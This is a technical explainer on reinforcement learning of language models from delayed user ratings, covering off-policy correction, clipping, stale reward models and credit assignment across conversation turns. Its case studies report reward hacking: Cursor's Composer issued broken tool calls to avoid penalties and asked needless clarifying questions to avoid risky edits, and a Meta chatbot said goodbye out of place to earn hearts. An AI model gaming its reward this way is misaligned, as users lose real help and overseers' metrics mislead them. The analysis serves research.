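Multiplying by $w$ replaces the old probability with the new one, so a weighted average over old texts equals a plain average over new ones. Each old paragraph about the tap gets a weight of 0.46, each list 1.26 and each joke 3.43. The weighted upvote rate of the old answers is then 6.9%, which is the new generator's true rate, although no reader has seen its answers yet.

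The site has to know $\mu(y \mid x)$, so it should save each token's probability when it writes an answer. Recomputing the probabilities later is less exact. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software that writes texts and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities even for the same model. The old generator must also have had some chance of writing everything that the new one writes, because the site can't reweight a text that the old generator never produced.

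For long texts the correction fails because the ratio is a product of one ratio per token. If each of an answer's 200 tokens is 2% more likely under the new generator, the ratio for the answer is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. If each token is 2% less likely, it is 0.018, so one answer of the first kind counts as much as nearly 3,000 of the second. A 2% change is small next to the 20% that PPO's clipping commonly allows. Training often favours a whole style, so most of the changes in a given answer can go the same way. If half the tokens instead become 2% more likely and half 2% less likely, the changes nearly cancel and the ratio is 0.96.

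Huang and colleagues measure the damage with the effective sample size,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the number of equally weighted texts that would give an estimate about as reliable. For 100 answers of which one has a weight of 52 and the rest have a weight of 1, it is about 8. Sparse votes make this worse. Four of those 100 answers can expect an upvote, and if the heavily weighted answer is among them, it counts for seventeen times as much as the other three together.

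Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, using answers written by versions of the model up to 10 updates old. They capped each answer's importance ratio at 8, which had delayed failure longest of the settings they tried. The effective sample size still shrank until a few answers dominated each update. The model then moved abruptly away from the version that had written its training data, and its accuracy collapsed.

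One remedy, VCPO, takes smaller steps when the effective sample size is low. It multiplies the normal step by the square root of the effective sample size divided by the actual one, so a batch of 100 answers with an effective size of 8 gets a step about 28% of the normal length. VCPO also chooses the baseline that makes the weighted estimate least noisy. With both changes, training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates. On a long task involving tools, VCPO with a lag of two updates matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

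### What clipping costs

PPO and GRPO give each token its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios across the whole text. Each ratio corrects for the choice of that token but not for the old generator having written everything before it, so some bias remains. Both methods also clip ratios, usually outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. With fresh text, clipping has an effect only after training has changed the generator. With old text, many ratios start outside the range. If a token in an upvoted answer has become 30% more likely since the site published the answer, its ratio is 1.3, and clipping removes that token from the update.

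In *Prosperity before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) study how clipping harms training on an older model's text. They stored each batch of answers to mathematics problems for 256 updates before training on it. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of clipped tokens rose from 0.05% to 1.22%. That share is still small, but the clipped tokens were mostly at points where the generator had several plausible ways to continue, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify". These words often determine the direction of the reasoning, so they are among the most useful to train on.

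Without clipping, the generator learned much faster at first, sometimes as fast as with fresh text, but later collapsed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that old text still contains enough information and that clipping discards too much of it. Their alternative, M2PO, squares the logarithm of each token's ratio and averages the results over the batch. If the average is above 0.04, M2PO drops the tokens with the largest values until the average is no longer above that limit. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this removed 0.06% of tokens. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on eight sets of mathematics problems. The "fresh" text is up to three updates old.

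| Model | GRPO, fresh text | GRPO, text 256 updates old | M2PO, text 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

M2PO trained on old text does about as well as GRPO trained on fresh text, or better. But the table doesn't include M2PO trained on fresh text, so we can't tell from it how much training on old text hurts M2PO's performance. Each figure also comes from the version of the model that scored best on these same problems during training, which favors methods that peak and then decline.

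Other work points to the same trade-off. In *BAPO* (2025), older text led to more clipping, less stable training and a faster loss of variety in the generator's text. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) widened the clipping range to 0–5, which restored strong early learning, but training later collapsed. It traced the collapse to tokens that came from below-average answers and had become much less likely since the older model wrote them. On a site with sparse votes, almost every answer is below average. With a baseline of 4%, for example, 960 of every 1,000 answers have an advantage of −0.04 and the other 40 have an advantage of 0.96. The kind of update linked to the collapse could therefore be common there, although each one would be small.

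### How much lag training tolerates

Most of this evidence comes from asynchronous training, which engineers adopted for speed, not because of late ratings. In synchronous training, processors that finish their answers sit idle until the longest answer in the batch is complete. In asynchronous training, some processors keep generating text while others update the generator, so the generator has changed slightly by the time it trains on each text. Researchers measure this lag in updates.

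A site can convert a delay in days into a lag in updates. If it trains once a day on answers that are 14 days old, its lag is 14 updates. With 100 updates a day, the lag is 1,400. If it makes no updates until the votes have come in, the data are on-policy however slowly readers vote, but the generator hardly improves.

The damage depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the texts. In their main tests on two Llama models, training was stable when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was at most 0.0000016, and collapsed when it was at least 0.0000032. Doubling the number of updates between refreshes therefore halved the highest safe learning rate.

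Among the runs that collapsed, a lower learning rate only postponed the failure, from 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ to 320 at 10⁻⁷. Some of these runs improved before they failed, so a rising reward is not enough to show that a setting is safe. Song and colleagues recommend testing a setting for the full length of the intended training run.

The product in this rule is roughly how much the generator can change between writing a text and training on it. If the rule also holds for user ratings, a site whose votes take twice as long to arrive would have to change its generator half as fast, whether it uses a few large updates or many small ones. This is an extrapolation, because Song and colleagues tested intervals of at most 32 updates and used rewards from an automatic check.

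Reported tolerances vary a great deal:

- *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) needs only one answer per prompt, which suits user ratings better than GRPO's groups. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it scored 6.8 points higher at a lag of about eight updates than GRPO did at a lag of about one.
- *RLAX* (2025) raised the greatest age at which it accepted texts from 16 updates to 32, which cut the time per update from 75 to 45 seconds. In other tests with a smaller model and very little data, a high lag slowed learning.
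- *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) made more updates on each batch of text, and accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number rose from 4 to 16.
- *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO on mathematics and code, with fewer samples.

These experiments used different models, learning rates and corrections, so they don't establish a single safe lag, measured in model updates. Methods designed for old text can evidently work at lags that make ordinary GRPO perform worse or fail.

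Some apparent damage from lag has other causes. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of the current model's answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of the previous version's, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer answers, which take longer to write and so are more likely to be unfinished when the next update comes. A site could also wrongly blame lag if some kinds of answer, such as detailed instructions, get their votes later than others.

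User ratings are harder to work with than the data in these experiments. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides lag into updates made while the generator is writing a text and updates made while the finished text waits for training. When votes arrive late, nearly all of the lag comes from the wait. Over a two-week wait, readers' questions can change as well as the generator, and the importance ratio corrects only for changes in the generator. It also doesn't correct for missing votes, so a site that trains directly on recent votes needs both the ratio and one of the corrections for late labels.

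### When the reward model goes out of date

Scoring the current generator's answers with a reward model keeps the texts on-policy, but the reward model itself learned from texts by older generators.

Suppose the old generator ended one answer in 10,000 by inviting the reader to write back. The site's 76,000 mature records would then include about eight such answers, probably none with an upvote. If the reward model scores this ending too high, training makes the ending common. Once half of the new answers end this way, the reward model is scoring them based on about eight examples. Importance ratios don't fix this, because they would weight each example by about 5,000 without adding any information about what readers think.

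AdLlama's repetitive ads and DialogRPT's trouble with machine-written replies fit this pattern. A KL penalty slows the generator's drift from familiar texts, but it limits how much the generator can improve.

The site can detect an outdated reward model by comparing predicted with actual upvote rates on the newest answers, after correcting for votes that haven't arrived yet. To repair the model, the site needs ratings of the new answers. How long this takes depends on how quickly the site can publish a new generator, collect reactions and train again.

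### Cursor Tab

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has shortened this loop to hours. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day. It predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor began training the model directly on programmers' reactions to its suggestions in 2025.

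Cursor wanted to stop showing suggestions that programmers would probably reject. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had used a separate filter that calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to suggest nothing when a suggestion wasn't worth making.

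In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximizes it makes a suggestion only above that threshold. The same method works for any threshold $c$, with a reward of $1 - c$ for acceptance and $-c$ for rejection. To publish only answers with at least a 3% chance of an upvote, the example site could use rewards of 0.97 and −0.03. The model never has to output its estimate of $p$. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the length of the suggestion.

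Jackson and colleagues used a policy gradient, so for the reason given above they wanted every update to use suggestions from the current model. After each update they released the new model to users and collected new reactions, with a full cycle taking 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, which is what the reward was designed to do. Cursor did not compare the short cycle with a longer one, so the result doesn't show how much the fresh data contributed.

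RLinf, an open-source project, rebuilt the same kind of loop in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025). The editor records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so even a missing reaction becomes a label almost immediately. Because each request has only one response, RLinf couldn't use GRPO and chose a version of PPO without a value model.

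RLinf had too few real users for training, so a language model rated the suggestions. Training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a model about twenty times its size. The larger model wasn't trained on these ratings, so some of the difference may reflect the rating model's preferences. The experiment shows that training with one response per request can work, but it didn't test the method with real users.

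### Cursor Composer

A suggestion in Tab is a single edit, while Cursor's Composer model is an agent that carries out whole requests by reading files, running commands and changing code. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its main training, on simulated coding tasks. That training is asynchronous, so the model that writes an answer can be older than the one being trained. To limit this lag, after every training step Cursor sends the updated model to the machines that write the answers, even mid-answer, so the later part of a long answer comes from a newer model.

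Because users are harder to simulate than computers, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an additional training stage that learns from real users. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no serious decline. A cycle takes about five hours, and users usually respond within an hour of an edit, so the data are fully or almost fully on-policy. Even so, the rewards are so noisy that progress requires large batches. The team expected older data to make training harder still and to raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

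Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. Edits by the newly trained version were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest and were published without margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to the signals used to build the reward, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent test would be.

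Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose that success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1 and a task has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, while a broken call gets no reward. Training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less probable, and since probabilities must sum to 1, other outputs become more probable. Training never penalizes broken calls, because they don't appear in the training data. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

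Discarding examples is harmless only if the generator can't influence which ones are discarded. The example site can safely leave out answers published in the last fourteen days, because an answer's wording doesn't affect its age. But if the site let readers vote down as well as up, and dropped every answer without a vote, bland answers that nobody rates would have the same advantage as Composer's broken calls. On difficult questions, where a real attempt often draws a downvote, the generator would learn to write answers that get no votes.

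The second problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the code it changed, so it couldn't lose anything for code it didn't write. Some of these questions are useful, just as it is useful for Tab to withhold a suggestion that would probably be wrong. But Tab loses potential reward whenever it withholds a good suggestion, whereas a quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The team noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall steeply, and changed the reward.

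Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to detect, because people who want their work done will complain, whereas a simulated test would just record a higher score. Detection works only if someone looks at more than the reward. The falling number of edits showed up in a separate measurement, and a five-hour cycle limits how far bad behavior can develop before the next check.

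Few sites could copy this schedule. In five hours the example site publishes about 208 answers, which will eventually get about eight upvotes, but probably fewer than one will arrive by the end of the cycle. Cursor's loop is short because Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours and its users react within seconds. A site whose readers take days to vote can't get feedback that quickly or in that volume through faster engineering.

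Cursor expects to face the same limit as its agents improve. An agent that works in the background for hours may get feedback from its user only when it finishes, so a single judgment would have to cover hours of decisions. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit. They are adapting their training loop to it, and the Composer 2 report lists better use of longer-term training signals as future work.

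## Which message in a conversation earned the rating

Chatbot users already give single ratings that cover many replies. A user who puts a heart on one message may be pleased with an earlier reply or with the whole conversation, but training on the log credits only that message.

### What a logged heart leaves out

Suppose people use a chatbot to write cover letters. The second reply contains the draft, which is good in half of the conversations and poor in the other half, and every conversation ends with a farewell. Nobody puts a heart on the draft, but 6% of users who got a good draft and 2% of those who got a poor one put a heart on the farewell. In the log, every draft has the label 0, and 4% of farewells have the label 1.

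A reward model trained on these records gives both good and poor drafts a score of 0. It can be more accurate on farewells because its input normally includes the earlier messages, so it can learn to predict 6% after a good draft and 2% after a poor one. This doesn't help the generator, because the draft is already a fixed part of the prompt when the generator trains on the farewell, and good and poor drafts still get the same score when it trains on the draft.

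Write $h_t$ for the conversation before reply $t$, $y_t$ for the reply, and $r(h_t, y_t)$ for the chance that this reply gets a heart. The full value of the reply includes the hearts that later replies receive because of it:

$$Q(h_t, y_t) = r(h_t, y_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k > t} r(h_k, y_k)\Big].$$

A good draft has a value of 0.06 and a poor one 0.02, all of it from the second term. Training on logged pairs keeps only the first term, as if the conversation ended with each reply. It also creates an incentive to replace the draft with a farewell, which might score 4% instead of 0, even though a user who never got a draft would have little reason to give a heart.

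### Meta's Love reactions

Han and colleagues' study of Love reactions shows this happening with real users. Because these heart reactions are so rare, the researchers assembled a million examples in which 10% of the replies had one. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with cross-entropy to predict the hearts. On 5,000 later conversations its AUC was 0.85, which is high for a model that predicts reactions to text. Some of that accuracy probably comes from recognizing the end of a conversation.

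Han and colleagues then tested whether the reward model could predict users' behavior. They averaged the model's scores for each of ten chatbot versions over the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the averages with the change in hearts when each version went live. The correlation was 0.95. None of the ten had been trained directly on hearts, so the reward model is evidently good at comparing ordinary versions of a chatbot. Its scores could still become unreliable once a generator is trained to raise them.

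To find out, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three also trained on a helpfulness score (weight 0.7) and a safety score (weight 0.3), both from models of annotators' judgments. For each prompt, the generator wrote four replies and trained on the best one. Training ran for roughly 10,000 steps with a KL penalty.

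| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reward model's average score for hearts | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. At a baseline rate of 0.1%, that means about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,280 for the aggressive version. The 95% intervals for the increase in hearts over the baseline are 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many. Even so, the aggressive version clearly collected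 more hearts than the baseline. The reward model ranked the versions correctly, but its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, more than the hearts did.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, so those percentages mean little. The differences in score are easier to interpret, and they show a real but modest loss. A difference of 0.25 means the baseline's reply wins about 56% of comparisons with the aggressive version's, and a difference of 0.07 means it wins about 52% against the moderate version's. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the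 team expected it to improve only tone and style.

### The "bye" hack

Users tend to give hearts as they close a chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The trained models learned this pattern. The aggressive version used the word four times as often as the baseline, and both trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation and it answered that it had been nice chatting. In another, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

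The extra goodbyes can explain only a small part of the 28% gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total. Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the warmer tone. The extra goodbyes and the missing questions come from the same error. A user who gets a question usually answers it, and any heart goes to a later reply, so the reward model learns that questions get no hearts.

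Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, because a warm goodbye can otherwise make up for a lack of help. This should discourage misplaced goodbyes, but it wouldn't credit the reply that pleased the user.

The researchers recognized that a label at the end of a long conversation is hard to attribute, and they ran an experiment on a public set of annotators' preferences. They discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the other 1 or 0. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. However, the annotators had judged the final reply, so every label belonged to the reply that carried it. The experiment therefore supports using single labels to rank answers, but it doesn't test what happens when the heart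 is on the wrong message.

### Hearts and retention

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. They fitted a logistic regression of retention on users' first-day reactions, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts sent and images requested. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

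These are correlations, because nobody assigned the hearts at random. A person who arrives curious about chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often, and the number of first-day prompts measures only part of that curiosity. So getting the same person to give one more heart might not make them return.

Even if the relation were causal, the effect would be very small. A 28% increase raises the share of messages that receive a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%, or by 0.028 percentage points. Based on the regression, that would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues suspect that the farewells increase short-term approval but reduce longer-term use.

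### CharacterFlywheel

Another team at Meta had a similar problem with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the underlying model, eight of them released after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward came from a model of annotators' preferences. The team also trained smaller models to predict five user signals: a heart, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

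They concluded that these user-signal models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because of four biases.

- Users often skipped the thumbs up on an early clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed. The model therefore preferred long answers to clarifying questions.
- Thumbs up tended to come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
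- The ratio of positive to negative labels varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict well by recognizing the type of conversation.
- The models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

Some of these biases do more damage than others. The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for every candidate reply to a given prompt, so their effects mostly cancel when training compares candidates, though they still waste the reward model's capacity, much as the subreddit did in KARMA. A preference for long answers or flattering farewells favors some candidates over others, so it wrongly trains the generator to produce them.

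Version 12 was the team's clearest failure. The team measured each version by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred its reply to the old version's. Successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65% on users' conversations. Version 12 reached 70.7% on those but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. In the live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the share of users who engaged on a typical day barely changed. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

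Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting of the reward models in general. Most of the reward came from annotators' preferences, so version 12 is weak evidence against user signals in particular. The team still cites it, along with the four biases, as a reason for caution. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two kinds of conversation, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again.

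The team kept two of the five user-signal models, the ones for continuing and for thumbs up, and uses them only to help rank samples in rejection sampling. The two signals may partly offset each other, since a farewell attracts thumbs up but rarely a further message. Ranking is gentler than reinforcement learning because it can choose only among replies the generator already writes. But it isn't safe by itself. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four samples, and after thousands of rounds their generator still learned to say "bye".

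Restricting the user signals doesn't solve the credit problem, because the rest of the training also handles one reply at a time. Nie and colleagues fix the conversation history and optimize only the final reply. Earlier messages still influence the result in a way that a better reward model can't prevent. Even after the team removed every emoji from the reward model's input, so that emojis could no longer affect the reward, the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the generator was copying the style of the earlier turns.

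### Rating the whole conversation

The simplest method gives every reply the rating of the whole conversation. Policy gradient training then makes each reply in a well-rated conversation more probable, including those that contributed nothing. The method is still correct on average, because a reply that makes no difference appears equally often in good and bad conversations, so the changes to its probability cancel out in the long run. A farewell that cuts the conversation short receives lower ratings on average, because it makes the user less likely to be satisfied with the whole conversation.

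A rating of a whole conversation is a noisy measure of any one reply. Suppose the rating is the sum of ten independent and equally variable contributions, one from each reply. For any one reply, the other nine contributions are noise, so comparing two ways of writing it takes about ten times as many conversations as it would if users rated each reply separately. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) makes the related objection that ratings of whole conversations dilute the few turns that decide whether a user is satisfied, and uses the original users' judgments of single turns instead.

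Crediting the whole conversation works when there are enough reliable outcomes. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents on conversations in which a simulated user asked for something, such as a change to a flight booking. They rewarded the agents only for whether the database ended in the right state. Across nine sets of tasks, the average success rate rose from 22.7% to 34.7% for an eight-billion-parameter model and from 25.4% to 42.5% for a 14-billion-parameter model. However, every one of these conversations had a verified result, and chatbot users usually leave no feedback.

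Even then, the outcome often produced no update. The method is a form of GRPO, which learns nothing from the outcome when all the conversations in a group succeed or all fail. This happened in 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one.

A common refinement credits each reply only with the rewards that come after it, since a reply can't have caused an earlier heart. *UserRL* (2025) compares equal credit for all turns with a version of this method that discounts later rewards. Discounting suits tasks where each turn has its own reward, but it's risky when the only rating comes at the end. With a discount of 10% per turn, a draft in the second of eight replies gets 53% as much credit as the farewell in the last, which brings back part of the original error. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes the same danger for agents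 that search in several steps, where rewards at the end can over-credit the last step or under-credit the decisions that mattered.

One could isolate a reply's effect by writing several alternatives to it and continuing the conversation from each one to the end. Doing this at every turn is impractical, since four alternatives at each of eight turns make $4^8$, or 65,536, conversations. *MICA* (2026), a method for emotional-support chatbots, avoids the branching by combining each turn's immediate reward with the total reward that followed it.

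### Crediting changes in predicted satisfaction

A cheaper way to estimate a reply's effect is to predict the final rating after every turn and see when the prediction changes. If $\hat{R}(h)$ is the predicted rating given the conversation so far, the credit for reply $t$ is

$$c_t = \hat{R}(h_{t+1}) - \hat{R}(h_t),$$

where $h_{t+1}$ adds the reply and the user's response to it. In the cover-letter example, the predicted chance of a heart starts at 4%. It rises to 6% after a good draft or falls to 2% after a poor one, and then stays there. The draft gets a credit of plus or minus two percentage points and the farewell gets zero, which is what the logged pairs got wrong. The credits also add up to the total change in the prediction, so none goes missing.

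Researchers working on spoken assistants have long tried to predict user satisfaction. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) collected 1,042 ratings of whole dialogues and predicted them partly from estimates for single turns. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) describes earlier turn-level models that used the user's next request as a clue, but researchers had to design such features by hand, and the features transferred poorly between systems.

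When a method assigns credit by changes in a predicted rating, the credits are only as good as the predictor. In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, RUDDER, on 1,656 video conversations between pairs of people. The conversations averaged 31 minutes, and afterwards the participants rated how positive they had felt. RUDDER's squared error in recovering these ratings was 286, worse than the 245 from always guessing the average.

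Lee and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give each turn a score so that the scores sum to the rating $R$, by minimizing the average of

$$\Big(R - \sum_t r(h_t, y_t)\Big)^2.$$

Kinds of remark that occur more often in well-rated conversations should then earn higher scores. But the loss constrains only the total of the scores, and many ways of dividing that total among the turns fit the rating almost equally well. The researchers therefore added a second loss that pulls a turn's score towards 1 if the listener's face looked positive and towards 0 otherwise. They call the combination GELI.

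*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide the final rating among the speaker's remarks, based on the transcript. A smaller reward model then learns to reproduce those scores. In one version, the language model also gets descriptions of the listener's tone of voice, gaze and facial expression. The table shows, in percent, how crowd workers judged replies from a Llama 2 model trained on each reward.

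| Reward used in training | Interesting | Would talk to again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 8.7 | 16.3 | 94.3 |
| Scores that sum to the rating | 2.7 | 2.3 | 69.0 |
| The same, guided by facial expressions (GELI) | 19.3 | 23.3 | 87.0 |
| Divided by a language model, transcript only | 18.0 | 20.0 | 93.7 |
| Divided by a language model, with listener's reactions | 21.7 | 21.3 | 94.7 |

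The second row shows that splitting a rating across turns using only the sum made the generator much worse than no training at all. Adding information about individual turns, either from faces or from a language model's reading of the conversation, fixed this.

The evidence for the language model is mixed on other datasets. On a collection of synthetic dialogues, the transcript-only version did no better than the original model on most social measures. On emotional-support conversations, the share of workers who would talk to the model again rose from 17% to 31% with the transcript alone and to 40% with the listener's reactions, but the share of sensible replies fell from 92% to 83% and 77%, respectively. Each generator was trained only once, and small changes in the instructions to the language model can change the scores considerably. The scores learned from transcripts alone were no higher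 for remarks that made the listener look pleased, so a plausible division of the rating may still not reflect how the listener reacted to each remark.

Simulated users offer a more direct measure. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks a user's emotional state and relationship with the chatbot, and updates both after every reply. These changes serve as rewards for single turns, so no other model has to judge the turns. The rewards measure the effect on a simulated user, who may not react as a real person would.

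### The user's next message

Real users' follow-up messages also provide evidence about individual replies. A message such as "That's not what I asked" usually refers to the reply just before it and arrives within a minute. A site can use these messages without asking anyone for a rating.

Zhao and colleagues added this kind of evidence to the customer-service training described above. They give the simulated user's response to each stretch of the agent's work a value $f$. It is +1 if the user confirms something, supplies information the agent asked for or closes the conversation. It is −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes the goal, and 0 if the response is vague. The method compares $f$ with the values at the same turn in other attempts at the request, and adds half of the result to the advantage from the final outcome:

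$$A_{k,t} = A_k^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,\frac{f_{k,t} - \mathrm{mean}(f_t)}{\mathrm{std}(f_t)}.$$

For example, if two of four attempts succeed, the outcome advantage is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Suppose the four reactions at the second turn are +1, +1, 0 and −1. If one failed attempt had the reaction +1 and the other had −1, their second turns get −1 + 0.45 = −0.55 and −1 − 0.75 = −1.75. Training still discourages both turns, but much less strongly where the user seemed to be making progress. Closing the conversation counts as a good reaction here, as it did for Meta's chatbot, but the check on the final database removes the incentive to end the conversation early.

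The average success rate rose by a further 5.9 points for the smaller model and 10.2 for the larger, in three training runs each. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from two sets of telecom tasks, and its success rate on one of them rose from 26% to 84%. On the other seven sets, the larger model gained an average of 0.4 points and the smaller model 2.7. In the telecom tasks, the user has to operate a phone and report what happened, so the user's next message often shows directly whether the last instruction worked. But when an agent edits a booking in a database, the customer can't see whether the edit is correct.

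In a control experiment relevant to the misplaced hearts, Zhao and colleagues moved every reaction by one turn, so that a neighboring stretch of the conversation got the credit. In a single run of the smaller model, average success was 33.9%, compared with 39.4% for correctly placed reactions and 34.7% for no reactions, so the one-turn shift removed the whole benefit. The simulator labelled its own reactions as it produced them, which is a large advantage over real chats, where a site would have to infer the reactions from the text.

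Feedback in users' later messages is difficult to detect automatically. Liu and colleagues read 109 real conversations and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages, mostly negative. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to sort the same messages into positive, negative and no feedback, it was right 55% of the time and found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Liu and colleagues also noticed that users sometimes praise a chatbot for complying with a harmful request, so rewarding the replies that precede praise can weaken the chatbot's safety training. Training on the praise and complaints with KTO gave mixed results. One model's score on a set of difficult user requests fell from 26.0 to between 21 and 24.

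Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid classifying the feedback. They show the generator the user's next message $o$ and ask how probable its earlier reply $y$ would have been, had it known what the user was about to write. The advantage is

$$A(x, y, o) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the conversation before the reply. If the user asks for a more formal version of an email, the informal draft becomes less probable in hindsight, and training makes such drafts rarer. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 times 4, the probability hardly changes, so almost nothing happens. The method makes the comparison token by token, which also spreads the credit within the reply.

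The researchers trained on 14,000 real conversations, in which users followed up on about 50,000 replies. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on all five benchmarks, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model to imitate the logged replies, which came from older GPT models, lowered its win rate on one benchmark from 37.9% to 18.9%, while learning from the users' follow-ups instead raised it to 46.1%. The useful information was therefore in the users' messages, and it was fairly concentrated in a small share of conversations. The 14,000 conversations came from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, which kept about 3% of the original log. With the same number of random conversations, the gains on everyday requests and instruction-following were roughly half as large, and performance on hard coding and mathematics prompts dropped slightly.

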